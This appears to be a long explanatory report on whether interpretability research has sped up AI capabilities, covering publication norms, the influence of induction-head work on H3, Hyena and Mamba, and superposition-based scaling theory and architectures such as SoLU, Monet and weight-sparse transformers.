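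The reported motive was commercial. Researchers told the newspaper that the company had held back work showing its own models performing badly and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. These second-hand accounts of internal rules don't define "strategic". The embargo could apply to a study of features inside Google's commercial models, but the accounts don't mention interpretability.

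Two months earlier, Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety team at Google DeepMind, had answered a question about bureaucracy in a recruitment post. He wrote that the bureaucracy sometimes tried to block things "for silly reasons" and added delays, but that his team escalated important cases to get the right decision. He was defending the team's productivity, and by his rough count Google DeepMind and Anthropic had produced similar numbers of AGI safety papers in 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI fewer. He didn't say how his team decides what to publish. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers were still publishing in the summer of 2026, so the stricter vetting hasn't stopped them, though it may have delayed or changed some of their work.

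### Three cases compared

The four publicly stated rules can be compared by applying them to the same results. The comparison is only an illustration, because the people who wrote the rules didn't consider these cases and some answers depend on how one reads a vague phrase.

The first case is a theory paper about toy models, like the one by Elhage and colleagues. It explains when networks use superposition and mentions a possible link to mixture-of-experts designs. The second is a set of trained sparse autoencoders for a model whose weights are already public. The third is a hypothetical interpretability finding that halves the cost of training a language model to a given level of performance.

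| Rule | Toy-model theory | Autoencoders for an open model | Finding that halves training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Chan | Trusted readers first, if the insight is foundational | Publish widely | Trusted readers first |
| Nanda | Publish | Publish | Reconsider if it adds no understanding |
| Soares | Publish, unless it could significantly advance capabilities | Publish | Share only within the network |
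| Conjecture | Probably secret at first | Probably public | Secret |

The rules differ most over the theory paper. Nanda would publish it because it improves understanding and gives a developer nothing to use directly. Hobbhahn and Chan rank foundational insights as the riskiest kind, so they might want trusted colleagues to read the paper before it is published. An author could reply that results from toy models may not apply to real networks. Under Conjecture's policy, the remark about mixture-of-experts models might show that the work could "conceivably" improve capabilities. The project would then start as secret, and the paper would need outside approval before publication.

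All four would probably allow the release of the autoencoders, which help people examine a model that anyone can already download and don't make it cheaper to run. But if the researchers had written a much faster training routine and included it in the software, Conjecture would presume that code was hazardous. Conjecture also preferred to restrict whole repositories, because individual files are harder to track, so one fast routine might hold up the entire release.

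The training discovery is the only one of the three that every rule gives some reason to withhold. Nanda's test gives the weakest reason. If the researchers had found the saving by working out how features form during training, readers would learn something about models from the paper, and it would pass the test as he worded it. His concern about direct effects suggests he would still hesitate.

The other three rules would restrict the finding but let different numbers of people see it. Conjecture might name five people, whereas a network like the one Soares proposed might have 100 members. If each person has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the secret, the chance that nobody leaks it is 95 per cent for the five and 37 per cent for the 100. The larger group would give safety researchers more chance to use the finding, but the finding would also be much more likely to reach developers who had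 made no promise about how to use it.

If the only restriction were an embargo like the one reported at Google DeepMind, every developer could read about the cheaper training method six months later. That delay might be long enough to protect a commercial lead, but it would only postpone the acceleration that the other rules are meant to prevent.

An independent researcher who made the same discovery would have trouble following most of these rules. They would have no coordinator, and they couldn't join the network Soares described because it was only something he hoped to see. They could still follow Hobbhahn and Chan's advice to ask someone more senior, but they would probably have to reveal at least part of the finding to get a useful answer.

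## Did earlier interpretability papers help others design new architectures?

In the publication debate, people most often cite the example of induction heads, not superposition. Anthropic's researchers described this mechanism before they wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*. Within a year of their main paper on induction heads, other researchers had drawn on it to design two architectures, H3 and Hyena (the one a forum reader raised with Olah). This is the clearest example of how an interpretability paper can lead to a new design, though it is still hard to say how much the paper contributed.

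### What an induction head does

Transformers move information between tokens with components called attention heads. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how two heads in different layers can work together to predict "Dursley". The earlier head copies information about each token into the token after it, so "Dursley" carries a record that it followed "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the later head, called an induction head, finds the token with that record and makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley". This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones the model never saw together in training.

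Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. The heads and this ability appeared in the same short period early in training, and removing the heads from small models without feedforward layers eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex.

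Olsson and colleagues also changed the transformer to test their hypothesis about induction heads. A one-layer model can't form these heads, because they need two layers, so the researchers blended each token's key, the signal that attention uses to find it, with the key of the token before. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper ones developed it earlier in training. Although the researchers made this change only to test a hypothesis, it shows that an explanation of a mechanism can suggest a design almost immediately.

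### What earlier state space models couldn't recall

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. State space models avoid this by keeping a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updating it at each token:

$$x_i = Ax_{i-1} + Bu_i, \qquad y_i = Cx_i + Du_i .$$

Here $u_i$ is the input at token $i$, $x_i$ is the state, $y_i$ is the output, and $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ are matrices. The compute needed to train on $N$ tokens of text grows roughly as $N \log N$. Going from 8,000 tokens to 64,000 multiplies the number of comparisons in attention by 64, but increases $N \log N$ only about tenfold.

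In 2022, these models were still worse than transformers at predicting text. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues investigated why, using two artificial tasks that they said were inspired by Olsson and colleagues. In the induction head task, a special marker appears among random tokens and again at the end, and the model has to produce the token that followed it the first time. In the associative recall task, the model sees several pairs and then the first item of one of them, and has to produce the second. For example, after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the correct answer is 2.

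The table shows the accuracy of two-layer models on these tasks, then the perplexity of larger models (about 125 million parameters) on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. S4D and Gated State Spaces are earlier state space models.

| Layer type | Induction head task (chance: 5%) | Associative recall (chance: 25%) | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
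|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the earlier models lacked two abilities, remembering the token that follows a particular event and comparing tokens across the sequence. They designed the H3 layer to provide both. It computes a query $Q$, a key $K$ and a value $V$ from each token, as attention does, and combines them as

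$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{shift}}(K) \odot V\big),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. In the simplest case, the shift part delays the key by one token, and the diagonal part adds up whatever it receives and keeps the total. The next table follows the part of a simplified layer that handles the key "a".

| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
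|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed key (was the last token "a"?) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stored value | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Query (is this token "a"?) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Like the first head in an induction circuit, the delayed key gives the layer information about the previous token. It also resembles the blended keys that Olsson and colleagues had tried. That resemblance may be a coincidence, because Fu and colleagues said their layer was loosely inspired by linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less compute.

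H3 nearly matched the transformer's perplexity, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the transformer by one point. But the new layer made much less difference in the hybrid. H3 beat Gated State Spaces by 3 points without attention, but by only 0.2 when both models had two attention layers. Gated State Spaces had barely beaten chance on the induction head task, so the attention layers presumably supplied most of the recall it lacked.

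The paper's best results all came from hybrids. The largest, with 2.7 billion parameters, reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times faster than a similar transformer, but that speed comes from the fixed-size state, which older state space models also had. A pure H3 model with 125 million parameters averaged 40.4 per cent on a set of language tasks without being shown examples, compared with 50.8 for GPT-Neo and 53.9 for the hybrid.

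### Hyena

Two months later, in *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), including Fu and Dao, tried to do without attention altogether. They took recall and induction tasks that they described as grounded in mechanistic interpretability, and made them harder with larger vocabularies and much longer sequences. They also added tasks such as counting and arithmetic. A model that can recall one of ten possible tokens may still fail when there are more to choose from, and these failures helped the researchers compare designs in minutes instead of training a full language model each time.

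The Hyena paper used the tasks to identify three properties of attention that seemed to explain its advantage. Its computation depends on the input, its number of parameters doesn't grow with the length of the text, and it can relate any two tokens at any distance. Hyena gets the same properties by combining two operations that take less compute. A long convolution mixes information from all earlier tokens, using weights that a small network generates, and gating multiplies the result by a signal computed from the input. A Hyena layer alternates between the two, and H3 is the special case with two rounds and a particular kind of convolution.

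Hyena scored 97.2 per cent on associative recall over 131,000 tokens, and none of the other attention-free designs scored above 2.3. The gains on real text were smaller. At 355 million parameters, after 15 billion tokens of training, Hyena had a perplexity of 9.2 and a GPT-style transformer 9.1. Hyena used about 18 per cent fewer FLOPs (reported as 20). The smaller pair of models used practically the same number of FLOPs. Hyena layers became faster than a highly optimised form of attention only at sequence lengths somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and were 100 times faster at 64,000.

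Poli and colleagues reported that the ranking of designs on their artificial tasks matched the ranking on the Pile. The match was weaker in the H3 results, where S4D did better than Gated State Spaces on both recall tasks but worse on web text.

### The forum case study

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes H3 as a real example of a risk that had been theoretical. The post says H3 and Hyena are unlikely to become the leading type of model or bring advanced AI much closer. Its larger concern is the papers' implication that understanding models better will make them more capable as well as safer. The post calls this a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research, but reaches no conclusion because secrecy would also have serious drawbacks.

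The commenter who appears to be Chan replied that researchers had credited interpretability for capability advances before, but that, as far as he knew, none of those advances had reached state-of-the-art models or persisted as models got larger. He thought attempts to build extra structure into neural networks usually ended this way, and mentioned the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computation eventually beat designs based on human insight. When someone asked for exceptions, he listed residual connections, layer normalisation and better ways of encoding a token's position.

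He didn't take this as proof that publishing was safe, because failures are too common to be strong evidence and, as Hobbhahn and Chan had argued, one success could matter a great deal. Suppose one new architecture in 50 reaches leading models. Two architectures such as H3 and Hyena would then both fail 96 per cent of the time, or 81 per cent of the time if interpretability made success five times as likely. He concluded that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction.

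Another commenter was more worried, because they thought there had been many more attempts to use interpretability for capabilities than for alignment, and the capability papers all seemed to rely on Anthropic's transformer circuits work. They argued that Anthropic had studied how transformers work in general, and that such unfocused research mostly produces capability improvements because those are the easiest results to use. For the same reason, they expected a solution to superposition to do net harm, unless advanced AI was close enough for the short-term safety benefits to matter more. They recommended studying models' values instead, and publishing only what bears on those values.

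In one reply, the writer disputed the assumption that new knowledge helps more with easy problems than with hard ones. If developers already have several ways to improve a model, another may not help them, whereas a single workable approach to a hard problem can be very valuable. By this argument, H3 might have mattered little because other people were already finding ways to make models faster, though the writer didn't claim to know whether that was true in practice.

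### From H3 to hybrid models

Dao later wrote *Mamba* (2023) with Albert Gu, which made it harder to argue that such advances don't persist. According to the survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), H3 was the first model to close most of the gap between state space layers and attention in language modelling. The remaining limitation was that state space layers updated their state the same way for every token. In Mamba, the update depends on the current token, so the model can store relevant tokens and ignore irrelevant ones.

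Gu and Dao tested this with the induction head task, which they credited to mechanistic interpretability and called surprisingly predictive of in-context learning. They trained a two-layer Mamba model on sequences of 256 tokens, and it solved the task perfectly on sequences of more than a million. On a related copying task, Mamba's layer reached 99.8 per cent accuracy, while a Hyena layer in the same architecture reached 28.4 per cent. They reported that Mamba was the first attention-free model to match the performance of a strong modern transformer recipe.

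Mamba still has a fixed-size state, so it can't reproduce an arbitrarily long random passage, whereas attention can look up every earlier token. Hybrid models combine the two kinds of layer, as Fu and colleagues had done. AI21's Jamba (2024) and IBM's Granite 4.0 (2025) both use Mamba layers alongside attention. In Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, the team behind another hybrid claims that these models beat transformers in theory and on benchmarks, including long-context tests. The team bases the theoretical claim on the range of functions a hybrid can express, not on the recall tasks.

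This line of research survived in released models, although the 2023 replies might have suggested otherwise. It is unclear whether it has reached the strongest models, because the companies that make them publish little about their architectures. The success of hybrids is also weaker evidence for the influence of induction heads than it seems, because H3's designers used the recall tasks to improve state space layers at something attention already did well, and a hybrid can rely on its attention layers for much of that recall.

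Researchers still credit the original paper, mostly as the source of a test task. *Zoology* (2023), a study of recall in efficient language models, cites it along with H3 and Hyena. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) uses the task as a benchmark and credits Olsson and colleagues for the idea behind it. The task also still influences designs. *Geometric SSM* (2025) extends it to triggers several tokens long, which are difficult for Mamba's core selection mechanism because it depends only on the current token. The paper proposes a layer that can remember the earlier part of the trigger.

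Interpretability researchers have also begun to study the new architectures. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba recognises repeated patterns but needs a longer context than transformers to do so. Interpretability research and architecture design now influence each other, and a finding about Mamba could also help someone improve it.

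### Three steps for judging influence

A claim that interpretability research improved a model can fail if the designers didn't credit the research, if the research didn't shape the design, or if the gain disappears in larger models. Checking these in order shows whether the research had a real effect or was only cited as a courtesy.

Acknowledgments are the easiest evidence of influence to find, but also the weakest. In a blog post, Poli and colleagues wrote that Hyena "would not have been possible without" earlier work, which included research on the mechanisms of transformers. The forum case study quotes only this part of the sentence. In the rest, they also thank the developers of earlier long-sequence models and of methods for long convolutions. One of the interpretability papers on the list is by Nanda and colleagues, apparently the grokking study that Nanda would have been surprised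 to find directly useful for capabilities. That study is hard to connect to any part of Hyena, except perhaps the arithmetic task among its benchmarks.

H3 is a good example of research contributing to a design, because the tasks exposed two missing abilities and Fu and colleagues added a component for each. But they attribute associative recall itself to a 2016 paper by Ba and colleagues, published six years before the work on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues added a reason to think that success on such a simple task mattered for real language models. That could have saved the designers a lot of searching, but it did not supply the design.

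Finally, the gain has to survive in larger models, against a strong transformer with the same training. The table applies all three steps.

| Architecture | Did the designers credit interpretability? | What did it contribute? | Did the gain survive at scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3 | Yes | Recall tasks that exposed two missing abilities | In hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters, but with little advantage over an older layer in the small hybrids |
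| Hyena | Yes | Harder versions of the tasks, used to compare designs | Shown only below 1 billion parameters |
| Mamba | Yes, for the induction head task | A test of whether the model could select what to remember | Yes, in released hybrids |

These three cases are closer to a single case of influence that lasted several years, because Dao worked on all of them and the later papers built on the earlier ones.

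Even if a design passes every step, interpretability research may have sped up its arrival only slightly. Showing a real gain would require knowing when the same architecture would have appeared without the research. The group had already been improving state space models and had a recall task from 2016 to test them with, so it might have noticed the same weakness on its own some months later. Nobody in the forum discussion estimated that delay.

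### What counts as interpretability?

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts credits interpretability not only with H3 but also with a later state space model called BASED and with improvements to the transformer itself. He says many fundamental improvements came from years of research on attention, including its unusually large values and its tendency to focus on a few tokens that carry little meaning. He accepts that much of this work was informal and relied on intuition and trial and error, but still counts it as interpretability.

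Potts's best example is position encoding, which is how a transformer tracks the order of tokens. Early models gave each position its own fixed code. Researchers studied what models had learned from these codes, found their limits, and developed schemes that helped make today's very long contexts possible. Potts offers this as an answer to the Bitter Lesson, since the new schemes didn't build human knowledge into the model and more scale wouldn't have fixed the old ones.

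The commenter who appears to be Chan had also listed better position encodings among the few structural changes that lasted, but did not credit interpretability for them. He and Potts agree about the improvement and differ only about which field should get credit for it. If interpretability means reverse-engineering the mechanisms inside a network, as Anthropic's circuits team does, its clearest contribution to architecture is the set of recall tasks behind H3 and its successors. Under a broader definition that includes any careful analysis of how a model behaves, interpretability has contributed to a large share of the progress in AI.

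The broad definition makes interpretability look much more useful to developers, but it is less helpful for deciding whether safety researchers should publish. Much of the analysis of attention came from people who were trying to improve models and would have done it regardless of what Anthropic released. A safety team deciding whether to publish a paper on superposition needs to know what that paper would add, and the narrower record is better evidence of that.

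Potts is less positive about safety, where he says he still has no success story. He wants the field to produce more concrete improvements to models and to diversify away from AI safety. His assessment matches one worry of the pessimists on the forum, that interpretability has so far done more to improve models than to make them safe, but he sees the improvements as an achievement.

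## Has superposition research led to more efficient architectures?

H3 and Hyena drew on research into induction heads. Superposition research has also influenced later work, including a theory of why larger models perform better and several architectures that try to reduce superposition. Compared with ordinary transformers, Anthropic's SoLU performed about as well, Monet scored slightly lower, and OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers needed at least 100 times as much compute. All three groups wanted models that are easier to understand, so their results are better evidence of how much performance or efficiency is lost in making models interpretable than of what a developer could achieve by aiming for efficiency.

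### Superposition as an explanation of scaling laws

A language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls smoothly as the model grows. The fall follows a power law, with each doubling in size cutting the size-dependent part of the loss by about the same fraction. Developers use this pattern, called a scaling law, to decide how large a model to train, but researchers haven't settled what causes it. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes superposition as a central cause.

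They started from the network in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which compresses a list of features and then restores it. With $n$ possible features and only $m$ dimensions, it computes

$$h = W^{T}x, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b),$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the restored version, and row $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction for feature $i$. The loss is the squared distance between $y$ and $x$. In the main experiments there were 1,000 features, between 10 and 100 dimensions, and on average one feature present in each input.

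Anthropic's researchers had changed the data and observed how much superposition resulted. Liu and colleagues controlled the amount directly with weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With strong decay, rare features lose their directions and the network keeps about as many features as it has dimensions. When the sign of the decay is reversed, training pulls every direction towards length 1, so even rare features keep their directions, which then have to overlap.

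With little superposition, the loss comes from the features the network doesn't represent, and is roughly proportional to the sum of their frequencies. The loss therefore follows a power law only if the frequencies do. If the $i$-th most common feature has frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss falls as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$.

With strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. Suppose only feature $j$ is present, at strength 1. The compressed activation is then $W_j$, and the reading for another feature $i$ is $W_i \cdot W_j$ before the bias and the ReLU. That reading should be zero, so the squared error is $(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$. For two random directions in $m$ dimensions, this error averages $1/m$, because a unit vector's $m$ squared coordinates add up to 1 and are equal on average. Doubling the width therefore halves the error if the feature frequencies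 aren't too uneven.

Training arranges the most important directions more evenly than chance would. The largest overlap among $\nu$ directions of length 1 can't be smaller than

$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}}.$$

For three arrows in a plane, $\kappa$ is ½, which is exactly the overlap between arrows 120 degrees apart. When there are far more directions than dimensions, $\kappa^2$ is close to $1/m$. So a better arrangement can lower the loss, but the loss still falls at about the same rate as the network gets wider.

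The difference between the two cases is large for language, where the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is roughly proportional to $1/i$. If there were 50,000 features and the network were widened from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions, the loss would halve with strong superposition. Without superposition, the total frequency of the ignored features would fall by only 18 per cent (from a value proportional to $\ln 50$ to one proportional to $\ln 25$).

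### Does the theory fit real models?

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the model's last matrix, which converts the final activation into a score for every token. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as $1/m$. They then fitted the models' losses with

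$$L = \frac{C_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0,$$

where $C_m$ is a constant and $L_0$ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on size, such as the uncertainty in language itself. The fitted exponent $\alpha_m$ was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. They also derived an exponent from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind's researchers had used to study scaling. In those models the number of parameters grows as $m^{2.52}$, and the size-dependent loss falls as the number of parameters to the power 0.35. Multiplying 2.52 by 0.35 gives 0.88, with an uncertainty of 0.06.

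Suppose a model with a width of 4,096 has a loss of 2.3, of which 0.5 depends on size. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width reduces that part to 0.27 and the total loss to 2.07. The wider model would have about 5.7 times as many parameters if it followed the Chinchilla pattern.

The agreement supports the theory but doesn't prove it. The exponent from the four families differs from 1 by more than twice its stated uncertainty. At least one other theory, which treats a model's parameters as many noisy attempts at the same task, predicts a loss proportional to one over width. Liu and colleagues think that theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. The toy network also has no transformer layers, so it can't account for the errors a real model makes because it has too few layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that well-designed models balance width against depth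 so that both sources of error shrink together, but they leave the effect of depth to future work. They also concede that they observed the toy model's behaviour but did not solve it rigorously.

### Would more superposition make models cheaper?

Developers can get some guidance from the theory without changing an architecture. Liu and colleagues conclude that nobody can make the loss on natural language fall much faster with width, because interference sets the exponent. They think a faster fall might be possible in specialised fields where a few features are far more common than the rest. For example, if the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature were proportional to $1/i^2$, their approximate formula $\alpha_m = 2(\alpha - 1)$ would give an exponent of 2, and doubling the width would divide the width-related loss by four. They also expect the gains from width to run out eventually.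 If tokens were the features, this would happen when the width reached the size of the vocabulary, but language may contain many more independent features than that.

Their suggestion about efficiency is more speculative. Since superposition lowers the loss at a given width, they think encouraging it could let smaller models match larger ones and make training more efficient. Their example is nGPT, an existing transformer design that keeps activations and rows of weights at length 1. This resembles the reversed weight decay in their toy model, and they note that nGPT improved performance. They also mention promising results from training methods that work without weight decay.

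These examples don't show that superposition research produced an efficiency gain. Liu and colleagues were interpreting designs that other people had already built, and they say only that the improvements may be due to superposition. They didn't train a language model with deliberately increased superposition to test this. If superposition is the cause, they expect it to lower $C_m$ more than it changes the exponent. That could still be valuable, because with the Chinchilla exponent, a 10 per cent reduction in $C_m$ would have the same effect as adding 35 per cent more parameters.

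This advice is nearly the opposite of the argument in *Toy Models of Superposition* that removing superposition could save computation. The two are compatible because that saving depends on skipping inactive neurons. A dense network can't skip them, so packing in more features is a good use of its dimensions.

The newer suggestion, to increase superposition, is less welcome to safety researchers. It could make models more efficient but harder to interpret, whereas a more efficient model without superposition would at least be easier to interpret. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their idea may cause difficulties for interpretability and AI safety.

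### SoLU and the price of removing superposition

Anthropic had measured part of the cost of removing superposition before its main paper on the subject appeared. In June 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the function that a transformer applies to its neurons. Their version, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its share of a softmax, a formula that gives most of the weight to the largest numbers in a list:

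$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

SoLU leaves the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but reduces each input in (1, 1, 1, 1) to ¼. A feature with its own neuron therefore passes through nearly intact, while a feature spread over many neurons becomes much weaker, so training favors putting features on single neurons.

Models that used SoLU on its own performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the largest models lost the most performance. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they would expect this if superposition was helping ordinary models.

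The figure is only a rough estimate of how much performance a model loses when superposition is reduced, because SoLU may also have made the models harder to train. To fix such training problems, the researchers added a layer normalisation step, which rescales a list of activations to a standard size. Performance then recovered almost completely. SoLU models with between 10 million and 50 billion parameters performed as well as ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and the researchers attributed the difference mostly to noise. SoLU slowed training by less than 1 per cent.

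The extra normalisation step may have restored the superposition too. When features are spread across many neurons, SoLU can make all the activations small, but the normalisation scales them back up. Later layers can then use these features, which researchers would tend to miss if they looked only at the neurons before this step. Elhage and colleagues found some evidence for this, and warned that SoLU might make some features easier to interpret while hiding others more deeply.

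To compare the interpretability of SoLU models with that of ordinary ones, Anthropic's researchers showed human evaluators 600 neurons without revealing which kind of model each came from. A neuron passed if evaluators found a single rule that explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60 per cent of SoLU neurons passed, compared with 35 per cent of ordinary ones. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 42 and 33 per cent. The researchers later became more pessimistic about the test, because a neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and to several others when weakly active.

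SoLU's designers based the architecture on the superposition hypothesis, and it performed as well as ordinary models, but no better. They considered parity important because they doubted that companies would spend millions of dollars more for an interpretable model of the same quality. By the same reasoning, a company with no interest in interpretability would have had little reason to switch to SoLU.

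### Monet's 262,144 experts

*MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025; first posted in December 2024) is an attempt to build sparse dictionary learning into a language model's training. It cites *Toy Models of Superposition* to explain why neurons respond to several concepts, and early sparse autoencoder papers as attempts to separate those concepts. Park and colleagues objected that replacing a finished model's activations with an autoencoder's imperfect reconstructions makes the model worse, so they wanted the model to learn separate units from the start.

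Park and colleagues use the experts of a mixture-of-experts model as their units. Most such models have few experts, so each has to cover unrelated subjects. The team wanted enough experts for each to specialise in one concept. An earlier design called PEER could use very large numbers of experts with one neuron each, but had to store every expert separately. At a width of 2,048, a million of these experts would take 4.3 billion parameters per layer.

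Monet avoids most of this storage by making experts from interchangeable halves. In its simpler version, a layer has 512 possible first halves and 512 possible second halves. Combining first half $i$ with second half $j$ gives the expert

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j,$$

where $U_i$ and $V_j$ are matrices, $b_i$ and $c_j$ are biases, and $\sigma$ is the function applied to the neurons. There are 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations, but the layer stores only 1,024 halves. Quadrupling the number of experts only doubles the number of parameters in them. A second version splits each expert differently, and performed better.

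Park and colleagues trained both versions of Monet and ordinary Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens. The table gives the better version's average scores on eight benchmarks, first without worked examples in the prompt and then with five.

| Parameters (ordinary, Monet) | Ordinary, no examples | Monet, no examples | Ordinary, five examples | Monet, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million, 850 million | 46.3% | 45.3% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
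| 1.3 billion, 1.4 billion | 48.4% | 47.8% | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 3.8 billion, 4.1 billion | 52.0% | 51.1% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

Monet was slightly worse than the ordinary transformer in every comparison, despite having 8 to 10 per cent more parameters. Park and colleagues describe this as competitive, which is reasonable for a model designed to be interpretable. The loss was smaller than when they inserted autoencoders into Google's Gemma 2 2B, which reduced the average from 57.1 to 47.3 per cent or lower. But a developer who wants a stronger model for the same number of parameters would choose the ordinary transformer.

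Monet also doesn't provide the saving in compute that the 2022 argument suggested. Sorting tokens among 262,144 experts would be impractical on ordinary hardware, so Park and colleagues calculate all 512 first halves for every token and multiply those that the router didn't choose by zero. Their design uses much less memory than storing every expert separately, but it still does most of the arithmetic.

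Its main advantage is that it makes a model easier to edit. When Park and colleagues deleted the experts that specialised in Python from a version trained on code, its score on Python problems fell by 30.6 percentage points, while its scores in five other programming languages fell by an average of 1.1. In a general model, deleting the 4.1 per cent of experts most associated with toxic text lowered the probability of a toxic continuation to a toxic prompt from 93 to 77 per cent, with no change in the average benchmark score. Developers could find this useful, but it does not make a model more capable or cheaper to run.

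### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

The largest measured loss of efficiency comes from OpenAI research. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights are exactly zero. They suggest that ordinary models may be hard to understand because of superposition, which they describe as the idea that a dense model approximates the computations of a much larger, untangled sparse model. They tried to train a model closer to that larger one directly.

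A neuron in a weight-sparse model connects to only a few of the numbers it could read from or write to, whereas a neuron in an ordinary transformer connects to all of them. Spreading a concept over many neurons therefore uses up scarce connections. After each training step, Gao and colleagues kept the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with dense models and gradually increased the number of zeros until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations.

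They tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python code. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of neurons and other components that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. One circuit, with 12 components and nine connections, determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. An early neuron detects any opening quotation mark, another distinguishes the two kinds, and an attention head copies the right kind to the end of the string.

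Capability fell as the weights became sparser. But making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both capability and interpretability. If compute depended only on the number of nonzero weights, wide and very sparse models might therefore look efficient.

Gao and colleagues report that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as dense models of comparable capability, largely because the zero weights form no regular pattern. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its general-purpose units, which can handle scattered numbers. On that ratio alone, a sparse calculation would have to skip about 94 per cent of the operations to match the speed of a dense one. Gao and colleagues found that the general-purpose units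 became the better choice only when fewer than 1 per cent of the weights were nonzero.

Their sparsest models are well past that point, but part of the training calculation stays dense, because choosing which weights to keep requires considering changes to all of them, including those that are currently zero. The researchers saw considerable room for improvement, for example by reviving neurons that had stopped being active. They still thought that such models could never match the hardware efficiency of dense ones, even on specialised chips, because fetching scattered weights individually needs extra wiring. They concluded that the models were unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

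The factor of 100 to 1,000 includes the effects of slow software and imperfect training, so it doesn't measure how much superposition alone saves. But it fits Casper's 2023 observation that techniques that make networks more interpretable often make them worse at their task. Even these models still mixed some concepts, especially on harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggested that a little superposition across small groups of neurons might be fundamentally useful to a model, though they thought wider models might eliminate it.

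OpenAI released the models' weights and code for viewing their circuits. A competitor would gain little from copying the inefficient architecture. The follow-up work has focused on interpretability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in dense models. Gao and colleagues hope to extend the method to models as capable as GPT-3, or to train a sparse counterpart of a frontier model on a narrow subject such as deception. Either would help researchers study ordinary models without replacing them.

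### Superposition in mixture-of-experts models

MoE models are the most plausible place to find a practical benefit, since leading developers already use them. *The Expert Strikes Back* tested existing MoE models and found that one neuron was often enough to identify a concept, while dense models often needed a larger group of neurons. This reduction in superposition appears to be a by-product of an architecture that developers had adopted for efficiency, rather than a design goal.

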